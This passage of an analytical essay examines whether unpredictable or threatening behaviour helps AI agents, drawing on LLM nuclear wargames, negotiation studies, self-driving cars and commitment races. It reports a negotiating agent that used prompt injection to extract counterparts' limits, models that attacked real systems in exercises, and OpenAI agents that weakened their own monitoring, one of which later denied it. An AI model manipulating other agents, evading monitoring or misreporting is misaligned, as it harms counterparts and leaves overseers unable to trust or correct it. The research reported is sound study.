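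Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This fairly answers the objection that the script determined everything, and GPT-5.2 also played Beta but never treated unpredictability as a strategy. But Payne's reply doesn't show that Gemini would have thought of the madman strategy without the prompt.

### Was restraint the weakness?

Opponents exploited GPT-5.2's empty threats as well as its predictable restraint. It made 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34 and seldom backed them up, and Claude's private reasoning described it as a bluffer. The match rates suggest that the problem was what opponents could predict about GPT-5.2, rather than predictability itself. Claude's actions matched its signals almost as often as GPT-5.2's did, and Claude won every game without a deadline.

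No model tried holding back unless attacked and then retaliating reliably, so the tournament can't show that a restrained agent has to become unpredictable to protect itself. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran for the full 40 turns. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne concludes that two sides who believe each other's threats may escalate faster, though the two games were single runs in different scenarios.

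GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is harder to explain as luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios from the games without deadlines, which were about alliances and shifts in world power. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

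### Deadlines on their own

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) did separate them. In each round, two models chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a model were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but only some of the models were told this.

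When the models weren't told how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When they were told it would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. This supports Payne's finding that a known end makes models more aggressive, but the timing was different. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 had waited until defeat was close. Most wars in the ten-round games began in the first round, because the models reasoned that peace would break down in the last round and worked backwards from there.

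The models' relative aggressiveness didn't carry over from Payne's experiment to Chupilkin's. In Chupilkin's, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with 96 per cent of its games ending in war across all the versions tested. Anthropic's Sonnet was the least warlike, with 33 per cent, and it started no wars in the basic version. The models weren't exactly the same as Payne's, and the game was much simpler. Still, anyone choosing a "restrained" model based on one experiment could easily pick the one that was most aggressive in another.

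Letting the models send public messages cut the share of games ending in war from 65 to 43 per cent. Some models used the messages to make themselves more predictable. In one game, a copy of GPT-5 promised to announce any attack a round in advance. Such assurances can help here because both sides prefer mutual peace to mutual war.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a crisis, which was whether to destroy a rival country that could not retaliate. Doing so guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and the scenario. It launched even when its side was winning easily, so the prospect of defeat can't be the only reason it does so. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never otherwise.

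Small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English, which it was already doing, raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. If someone edited the prompt, a rival who had studied the model's past behaviour could be badly wrong about its next decision.

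### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, with no opponent or score. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts. They asked every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

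The models recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use. The share of answers choosing either one ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, but every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. A government following such advice could make nuclear threats that the model wouldn't recommend carrying out, which would raise the credibility problem again. The benchmark can't confirm this, because none of its questions cover what to do after a rival has defied a threat.

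Payne, by contrast, reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his games. The two results are closer than they look, partly because his figure counts games rather than individual choices, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include one. His count also covers everything ranked above a tactical strike on the ladder, including threats to destroy cities. A scoring system that rewarded escalation may explain the rest of the gap.

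The benchmark also measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and for 42 per cent of the questions it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This randomness differs from a mixed strategy or a threat with known odds because nobody chose the probabilities, and a government that asked only once wouldn't know that another run might have produced a different answer.

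Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with all five answers agreeing 72 per cent of the time. It was also the most extreme, choosing both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. This result does not support the idea that Gemini models are erratic by nature, although consistent answers across runs don't show that a model's actions match its signals, and Payne's tournament used a different Gemini model.

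On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may reflect their real policies. Others may come from how developers trained the models, but the study can't establish the cause. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the country, of at most about 8 percentage points.

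Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what a threat involves, because no opponent responds and the choice has no consequences. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) instead used games in which opponents respond. Eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, acting as six governments and alliances. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and the same wording halved the chance of any peaceful settlement. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back down to nearly its normal level. As in Payne's games, the prospect of coercion mostly led to resistance.

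### Comparisons with human players

These results don't show whether people would have behaved better, because neither the benchmark nor Payne's study tested people for comparison. In an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but those models are long out of date.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with groups of students who had played the same four crisis simulations at American universities. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models therefore matched the students little more often than chance.

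The models weren't uniformly more aggressive than the students, however. Both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range. The comparison uses only 108 human decisions, made by students rather than officials. It also can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, which might not have been much more often than the students agreed with the models.

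These students and models played separately, but people have also played directly against an AI adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. It concludes that AI can sustain an effective adversary role and put human decision-makers under pressure. The designers had given the AI a model of Russian priorities that included limits on escalation, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a language model would do without that guidance. Players under pressure also do not necessarily make concessions, and in a wargame they can hold out without risking a real war.

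## Unpredictable agents in negotiation and in traffic

Price negotiations and road crossings let researchers test whether erratic or threatening behaviour benefits an agent when the stakes are ordinary. An agent that holds out in either loses real money or time, unlike in a wargame, and both situations are so common that researchers can count who gives way.

### Negotiators with changing moods

Earlier research had found that angry negotiators win concessions because they seem tough and likely to walk away. Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues (2013), in *The advantages of being unpredictable*, asked whether a negotiator whose emotions keep changing does even better. They ran three experiments:

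1. Pairs of people negotiated face to face. One person in each pair either expressed anger throughout or alternated between anger and happiness.
2. Participants received angry messages, happy messages or a mixture of the two from a simulated opponent.
3. Participants read about a negotiator who either stayed angry or alternated between anger and disappointment.

In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator. They also felt less in control of the outcome, and this feeling statistically accounted for the extra concessions.

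According to a summary by Rice University's business school, management students in the first experiment negotiated a business venture from a script. The proposals stayed the same while the emotions varied, so tougher offers can't explain the result. Happiness can't fully explain it either, because the third experiment alternated two negative emotions.

This resembles a mild form of madman theory, but it works differently. Ellsberg's blackmailer needs the target to believe a threat, whereas these negotiators' counterparts made concessions because they wanted the uncertainty to end. Sinaceur says in INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating* that people who feel out of control have "an excuse to give in".

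The first and third experiments compared changing moods only with constant anger, so they don't show that a moody negotiator does better than a calm one. Sinaceur also found that starting happy and then turning angry worked better than the reverse. He advises negotiators to show anger late and rarely, so that it seems to concern a specific issue. This advice resembles the limited, situational madness that McManus thought could help a leader more than it resembles general volatility.

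The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* warns that the findings don't settle whether faking an unpredictable nature helps or hurts. The emotions in the first experiment were scripted, so they were already fake in a sense, but the other side had no history with the negotiator that might have exposed the act. The Rice summary says the researchers thought longer dealings might require a more measured approach. It adds that mood swings are unlikely to sway someone who already has an attractive offer elsewhere.

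Sinaceur advises people facing such a negotiator to take a break, go back to the targets they set earlier and remember that the anger may be a show. Software could follow this advice more easily than a person can, since its owner can fix its price limit in advance, but language models don't necessarily follow the advice.

### Begging, insults and confusion

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had models bargain with each other in three games. In one, they traded resources. In another, a seller whose costs were 40 faced a buyer willing to pay up to 60. The third was an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, in which the players split $100 or got nothing. The models are long out of date, but the experiment separates tactics that people often lump together.

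Bianchi and colleagues tested the tactics by using GPT-4 on both sides and giving the second player a personality. A "desperate" player had to fake despair and beg, and a "cunning" one had to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by as much as 20 per cent. In the ultimatum game, a second player without a personality almost never got the larger share, while the cunning player got it in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner. That figure leaves out games that ended with no deal, in which both players got nothing. Because more games ended that way, the cunning player's average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults.

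Neither tactic was unpredictable, since the cunning player was instructed to be hostile and the desperate one to beg. Begging resembles commitment more than madness. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which gave models similar personalities, one negotiator pleads, "I can't go lower without defaulting on my loans." Schelling's house buyer makes the same move, except that here the negotiator does not have to prove the loans exist. According to the paper, emotional pressure can make a counterpart yield briefly, but too much can provoke resistance.

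Behavior closer to real irrationality once helped a model by accident in the 2024 experiments. GPT-4 offered an even split to GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which replied with a trade that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money, and GPT-3.5 accepted. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that someone could deliberately use such errors to manipulate a model.

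The confusion hurt GPT-3.5 too. In a fifth of its buying and selling games, it treated the cost of making the goods as the price it was supposed to sell them for. An agent that makes random mistakes will sometimes unsettle its opponent, but it can't limit its mistakes to the ones that help.

Newer models also bargained badly in ways that had little to do with strategy. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared several OpenAI models with human negotiators and found that the models used a much narrower range of approaches. GPT-4.1-mini mostly kept to one basic strategy but sometimes made large, badly placed concessions. Some models, especially o4-mini, invented offers from other buyers or sellers. Such a lie works only if the other side believes it, so a reputation for erratic behaviour would, if anything, make it less effective.

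### What 120,000 negotiations rewarded

The largest experiment of this kind was a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. The agents negotiated a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them.

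Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests), and an agent could have both.

| | Deals reached | Share claimed when there was a deal | Counterpart's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | More | Smaller | Higher |
| More dominant agents | No clear effect | Larger | No clear effect |

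Warm agents got less from each deal in the lease and job negotiations but earned more overall, because they reached agreement more often. For example, if an agent can get $50 from a deal by being pleasant and $60 by being harsh, being harsh earns more on average only if it reduces the chance of a deal by less than a sixth.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the model reading them would follow them. It got its counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then answered any worse offer by asking how it was supposed to accept that. Its counterparts' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent of agents. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and protected its plans from such attacks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked in the top 7 per cent for value claimed, and its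 counterparts were among the most satisfied.

None of the successful approaches depended on being unpredictable. The competition couldn't have tested unpredictability properly, because the organisers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to a low 0.20 so that agents would follow their instructions faithfully. Nobody has shown from these data that an agent which randomly alternated between warmth and threats would do worse, but it would have to beat agents that got good results by being consistently pleasant and well prepared.

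Every negotiation in the competition was also a single encounter, so an agent never met a counterpart it had cheated again. Businesses often deal with each other repeatedly. Walmart, for example, has used an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts since 2022, and a supplier that feels cheated can remember it. Suppose a harsh tactic brings in an extra $10 once, and the relationship would otherwise produce nine more deals worth $50 each. The tactic loses money on average if it has more than about a 2 per cent chance of ending the relationship. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth may matter more when agents can remember past dealings, but they haven't tested this.

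### What people tell their agents to do

Owners who send an agent to bargain don't have to insult anyone in person or sit through an angry silence, which might make them more ruthless. But writing a general policy in advance might make them think about what is fair instead of reacting to the last offer.

The competition is limited evidence of how people use this freedom. Some entrants wrote warm instructions and others exploitative ones. The entrant who devised the prompt injection strategy said they worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations, so at least one professional was willing to trick a counterpart's software. But the organisers ranked agents on the counterpart's satisfaction as well as on the value the agents claimed, which gave every entrant a reason to be pleasant. Purchasing staff who are paid according to the discounts they get would not have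 that reason.

The competition therefore can't show whether delegation makes people fairer or harsher. Testing that would require the same people, or similar ones, to bargain for the same rewards both in person and through an agent. The competition does show that an owner's instructions can change the results considerably even when every agent runs on the same model. It also gives owners some reason to care how their agents treat other agents, since the agents' satisfaction ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings.

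### The car that always stops

A self-driving car and a pedestrian often have to settle which of them goes first. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models this as a game of chicken. Most pedestrians let human drivers go first even when the law gives pedestrians priority, because pedestrians have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Human drivers therefore benefit from a threat that leaves something to chance, although they never chose to make one.

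A self-driving car that reliably obeys the law gives up the advantage of being unpredictable. Pedestrians can cross in front of it "with impunity" if it has enough room to brake, according to Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, and that self-driving cars can't. Pedestrians, by contrast, gain a reason to be unpredictable, since stepping towards the road may be enough to make the car slow down.

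Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which pedestrians cross more boldly if they think a computer is driving rather than a human. A fleet makes the problem worse because every car may run the same software, so a pedestrian could apply what they learn from one car to the others. They learn much less about the next driver from a human driver, because human drivers differ.

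In the extreme case, which engineers call the freezing robot problem, a car that gives way to everyone in a busy street never gets anywhere. Pedestrians who exploit this caution gain time while passengers lose it, so the result isn't necessarily a disaster for society. Millard-Ball thinks cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or could accept slower cars and redesign streets for people on foot.

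### How small a risk would be enough

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018) worked out how a car could avoid freezing in place. In their Sequential Chicken model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Moving slowly wastes time, but reaching the point together is far worse for both. The value of each position depends on the positions that can follow it, so they solved the game by working backwards from the end.

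If both agents play optimally, each chooses at random whether to slow down, and the chance of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. Nearly every encounter ends this way, but there is always a small chance that neither slows in time. Fox and colleagues conclude that if the two can signal only through their positions, optimal play must include some chance of a collision.

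The formula for fractional threats shows roughly how small the chance could be. Suppose a pedestrian saves 5 seconds by stepping out and considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. Then *X*, the loss from punishment relative to the gain from unpunished defiance, is 200,000, so the car has to keep going slightly more than once in 200,000 times to deter the pedestrian.

This is still a terrible policy for a large fleet. At those odds, a fleet with a million such encounters a day would deliberately hit someone about every two days if one pedestrian in ten stepped out regardless. The victims would be people the threat could never influence, such as small children and anyone who didn't know about it. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) calls deliberately causing an occasional crash "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution".

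The threat might not work either, because pedestrians can't tell what the odds are. Someone who steps out 1,000 times would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being hit, and would probably conclude that the cars always stop. To deter pedestrians, the company would have to advertise its policy, which few regulators would allow.

The model's predictions are also not entirely clear when the players are unequal. Camara and Fox report that the weaker party becomes more likely to give way, and that this gives drivers a selfish reason to buy heavier vehicles until everyone else has one too. In the random equilibrium of simple chicken, however, each side's odds depend only on the other's payoffs. If the pedestrian's loss in a crash rises from 5 to 100, the car drives on one time in 100 instead of one in five. The advice for a car designer may therefore depend on which model and which equilibrium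 the designer picks.

### Pedestrians against a real vehicle

Until recently, researchers had tested Sequential Chicken only with board games, people walking towards each other, and virtual reality. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put it into a small, real vehicle that carries one passenger. Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The researchers told them that it would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them.

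Pedestrians became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts, and those who gave way nearly always did so before reaching the crossing point. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the contested situations recorded. That figure doesn't show how often they would go first on a real street, because the experimenter kept the contests close by starting the vehicle nearer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the pedestrian gave way.

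The vehicle treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated being in the same place as the vehicle as equivalent to losing only 3 seconds. That is far too low for a real risk of being run over, but the vehicle moved at just 0.2 metres a second, and a passenger could cut its power at any time. Three participants forced an emergency stop, and all three said afterwards they had been testing the passenger and wouldn't have been so aggressive without that protection.

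Another reason for the low figure, Soni and Fox suggest, is that the pedestrians were avoiding an uncomfortably close vehicle rather than a collision. Participants in an earlier virtual reality experiment, who could see the car hit them, behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth far more than saving time.

The experiment shows that people respond to a vehicle that doesn't always give way. It didn't include a vehicle that always gave way, so it can't show how much time the strategy saves. It also can't separate the effect of the vehicle's random choices from the effect of its being more assertive.

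### Penalties that don't injure anyone

A car doesn't need to threaten pedestrians with death if they will give way to avoid discomfort. Camara and Fox discuss sounding the horn, spraying water at people who deliberately block the car, and moving close enough to make them uneasy. Suppose a pedestrian would wait 20 seconds to avoid a blast of the horn, and stepping out in front of the car saves 5 seconds. To deter the pedestrian, the car has to sound the horn more than one time in four. It could also do so every time, so it doesn't need randomness.

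As with Schelling's grenade and tear gas, a smaller punishment lets the car be both firm and predictable. Pedestrians also have good assurance that they won't be honked at or sprayed if they wait on the pavement.

Moving close to people is harder to do safely. In *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, Camara and Fox calculate where a pedestrian has to rely on the car to stop. For a car moving at speed *v*, two distances matter:

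stopping distance = *v* × car's reaction time + *v*²/(2*μg*)

escape distance = *v* × pedestrian's reaction time + car's width × *v*/pedestrian's speed

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. If the car is beyond the escape distance, pedestrians can get across even if it doesn't react. If it is within the stopping distance, nobody can prevent a collision. Between the two distances, only the car can prevent one.

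A car 2 metres wide travelling at 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour) can stop in about 4 metres if it reacts in half a second and the coefficient of friction is 0.7. A pedestrian who reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 metres a second can get out of its way only if it is at least about 12 metres away. Between those distances, the car could frighten the pedestrian by braking late. In Schelling's terms, though, the car then has the last clear chance to avoid a collision, so its designers have to be certain that it will see the person and brake in time. A startled pedestrian may also stumble or run the wrong way.

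Better communication might reduce the need for pressure. Fox and colleagues propose other forms of signalling to reduce the chance of a collision in their model. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, says many studies report that reciprocity, altruism and negotiation make automated driving more robust and easier for people to deal with at junctions without traffic lights.

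### Robotaxis on city streets

The freezing robot problem evidently hasn't stopped driverless taxis from spreading, though pedestrians may still take advantage of them. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying its cars to 15 American cities and counting, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The Star also reports that the cars keep encountering unexpected situations they have no script for. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a November 2026 video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. A single incident is not evidence that anyone designed the car to drive assertively.

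Such behaviour also would not work the way Fox and colleagues want a small risk to work. Their car is more dangerous only to someone who steps in front of it. A car that acts strangely for reasons nobody outside it can work out also endangers people who wait, so waiting gives them little assurance of safety.

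## Where the arguments fail or hold for deployed AI agents

The cases so far suggest that a threat that leaves something to chance works only if the target sees the risk, the threatener controls how large it is, the risk ends when the target complies, and the threatener would suffer enough from a disaster to be careful. Schelling's roped climbers meet all four conditions, since both can see the edge, each chooses how near to step, the danger ends when they step back, and a fall kills them both. Nixon's secret alert did not meet them all, because the Soviets couldn't tell what it was for.

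No experiment has tested deployed AI agents against these conditions, so most of what follows about such agents is inferred from simple arithmetic and from evidence on people and simulated agents.

### What the other side can see and stop

The principal of an AI agent can show the other side a risk more easily than a government can. The principal can publish the odds that its agent will walk away from a deal, and settle each case with a lottery that the other side can verify. Without such a lottery, the other side sees only the agent's messages, and a principal could easily make a false claim that its agent abandons one deal in ten.

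Controlling the size of the risk is harder. A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that an agent causes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a new model or a slightly reworded prompt can make them out of date. In Touchent's simulation, slight rewording sharply changed behaviour. A deliberate lottery has exact odds, but it adds to whatever unknown risk the agent already carries.

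Complying with a threat ends the risk only if the risk depends on how the other side behaves. An agent that sometimes refuses unfair offers, for example, stops refusing when the offers become fair. But a fault in a model remains whatever the other side does, so the other side has no assurance that complying will end the risk.

### Who pays for the punishment

An agent's principal may bear little of the loss from carrying out a threat. In the earlier model of fractional threats, no threat was worth making when the threatener's loss from punishing, *Y*, was 9 and targets' resolve varied across the whole range. A threat that was sure to be carried out had an expected payoff of −1.0, because a fifth of targets defied it.

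Now suppose that bystanders bear nine tenths of the loss. The threatener's own *Y* drops to 0.9, and threatening certain punishment becomes its best choice, worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.62. Bystanders lose 8.1 one time in five, an average of 1.62, so the threatener and bystanders together still lose 1.0. For example, if a lender's agent carries out a threat to freeze a supplier's account, the supplier's employees may go unpaid while the lender loses very little.

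Leaders can shift blame as well as money. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that people who see AI systems as increasingly human will hold those systems responsible for decisions, letting political and military leaders "off the moral hook". A leader who expects voters to blame the AI system has a smaller *Y*.

Liability could make the principal bear the cost. If a court made the lender pay for all the harm the frozen account caused, *Y* would return to 9 and the threat would no longer be worthwhile. This works only if the victims can trace the harm to the agent and the principal can afford to pay.

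### A small risk, a million times

Suppose an agent's owner gains 1 unit per encounter from a threat, but each encounter carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in which the owner loses 999 units. The average loss is about 0.1 units per encounter, so the owner gains on average from the threat. Over a million encounters, the same policy causes about 100 disasters. Governments in Schelling's examples faced a few crises in a generation, whereas a widely used agent could have a million encounters in a short time.

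If the disasters are independent, their number will stay fairly close to 100 a day. But copies of one model share its flaws, so many can fail at once. Suppose an agent has a million encounters a day and a flaw that causes 10,000 disasters, but only on one day in 100. The average is still 100 a day, but an owner who watched the agent for a month would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

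Several incidents show copies of a model repeating the same mistake, though none was a disaster on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Claude models that attacked real systems during hacking exercises. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic stresses that each incident involved a single copy and that none tried to coordinate with other agents, but copies with the same flaw can make the same mistake without coordinating.

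SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a larger case, in which researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Readers can't tell from the number of posts how many agents wrote them, and filling a disused wiki does little damage. But the case shows how far unintended behaviour can spread before the public hears of it.

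### When both sides commit at once

In the cases so far, only one side makes threats. Suppose two agents are playing chicken, and each principal has probability *c* of locking its agent into driving straight, without knowing what the other principal has done. If the principals' choices are independent, the agents collide with probability *c*².

| Chance that each side locks in | Collision if the choices are independent | Collision if both always choose alike |
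|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

The last column shows the extreme case in which both principals ask copies of the same model for advice and always get the same answer. Real agents would probably fall between the two columns.

Mistaken beliefs can make matters worse. With the payoffs used earlier, locking in is the better choice if the rival has less than a 20% chance of locking in too. If two principals each put that chance at 10%, both will lock in and their agents will certainly crash.

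Each side also has a reason to enter a commitment race, because the first to bind itself wins if the other finds out in time. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their choices. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The race depends on the order in which they learn about each other, not on clock time. Each agent gains by committing early, so it makes its most important decisions before it has learned much about the others.

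In his example, two AI systems independently decide to punish anyone who bullies them. Both count demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but they calculate fair shares with slightly different formulas. Years later they meet and end up at war, although each was only trying to protect itself.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that people seldom get into such fights. He replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could do it just by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and she was lucky that she couldn't commit to it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and nobody has observed one between deployed agents.

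A commitment helps only by changing what the rival does, so a commitment the rival can't observe gains nothing. If the rival drives on one time in five, a secretly committed driver scores 1 four times in five and −5 otherwise, for an average of −0.2. A driver who chooses at random has the same average. The committed driver also can no longer swerve after seeing the rival throw out the steering wheel.

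Even a commitment that the rival can eventually check is dangerous if checking takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made one too. But a rival that knew about this promise could make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal, so both may prefer a commitment they can't withdraw.

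Today's agents are probably some way from such a race, because their commitments are hard to check and easy to undo. This limits the danger, but it also means an agent's supposed commitment gives its principal little leverage.

### Tactic or malfunction

An agent that acts erratically on purpose also has to convince others that it isn't broken. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These were internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't rank the incidents among its most severe (Reuters, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). The reason for the behaviour was still unknown two days after the disclosure (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves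 out of being monitored*, 2026). If a developer can't explain its own agent's behaviour, an outsider who sees only a few messages is unlikely to be able to.

The Claude incidents were hard to interpret too. The Next Web blames the misconfiguration and says no model decided to break out. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises and in some cases tried to stop. Yet when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Most outsiders have less information than Anthropic. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that public accounts often contain too little information to interpret easily.

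Suppose that 1 per cent of agents act erratically as a tactic and that faults make another 5 per cent look the same. Then only about one in six erratic agents is using a tactic. Conceding to a faulty agent achieves nothing, so the sensible response is to stop dealing with it and contact its owner. The confusion can also help an owner who wants to attack and deny it, because a deliberate attack looks like another malfunction.

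Developers' published rules of conduct for their models generally require the models to accept human oversight and correction. Unlike Schelling's roulette box, an agent that follows such a rule can be stopped, so its rival can hold out in the hope that a person will intervene. The agent therefore loses some leverage, but the rule also lets people stop an agent that has gone wrong. That trade-off seems worth making as long as developers can't explain some of their agents' behaviour.

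### Firm without being erratic

Defenders of unpredictability can reply that others will exploit an agent whose restraint they can count on. GPT-5.2's opponents did so in Payne's tournament, and pedestrians have good reason to do the same to a car that always stops. Language models may be even easier targets than these cases suggest. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong models tested while preparing the experiments often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim ends an advertising campaign. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

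An agent needs some way to penalize exploitation, but the penalty can be predictable. For example, a company could publish a rule that its purchasing agent suspends talks for 30 days with any supplier that makes threats. This penalty is small, certain and easy to avoid, and it mostly affects only the company and the supplier. Each time the agent enforces the rule, other suppliers have more reason to believe it.

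Published rules also have a weakness, because they show others exactly how much the agent will tolerate. A supplier who knows that the agent accepts price rises of up to 3 per cent will ask for 2.9 per cent. The company can accept that if it chose the limit carefully.

Hidden random checks help deter cheating. Suppose a supplier can gain $10 by padding an invoice and the agent checks one invoice in five. A fixed penalty of more than $40 makes padding unprofitable on average, even if the supplier knows the penalty and the rate of checking. The agent hides only which invoices it will check. This is a suitable use of a mixed strategy because the supplier knows what will happen if it gets caught, and an honest supplier faces no penalty.

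### Surrogate goals

Firm rules don't protect a principal from someone who makes a threat anyway and carries it out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues therefore tried to make the punishment harmless without changing the bargaining. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his AI agent an additional aim, called a surrogate goal, that makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

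Suppose the agent refuses six times in ten, Alice carries out her threat after half of those refusals, and the advertisements would cost Bob $500. The original threat costs Bob $150 on average plus whatever his agent concedes, while the threat to burn money costs him only the concessions.

Alice has no particular reason to switch if both threats work equally well, so the Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate. The substitute threat also mustn't cost her more than the original. If $100 of advertisements would bring her $30 of new business, their net cost is only $70, so burning $100 is worse for her.

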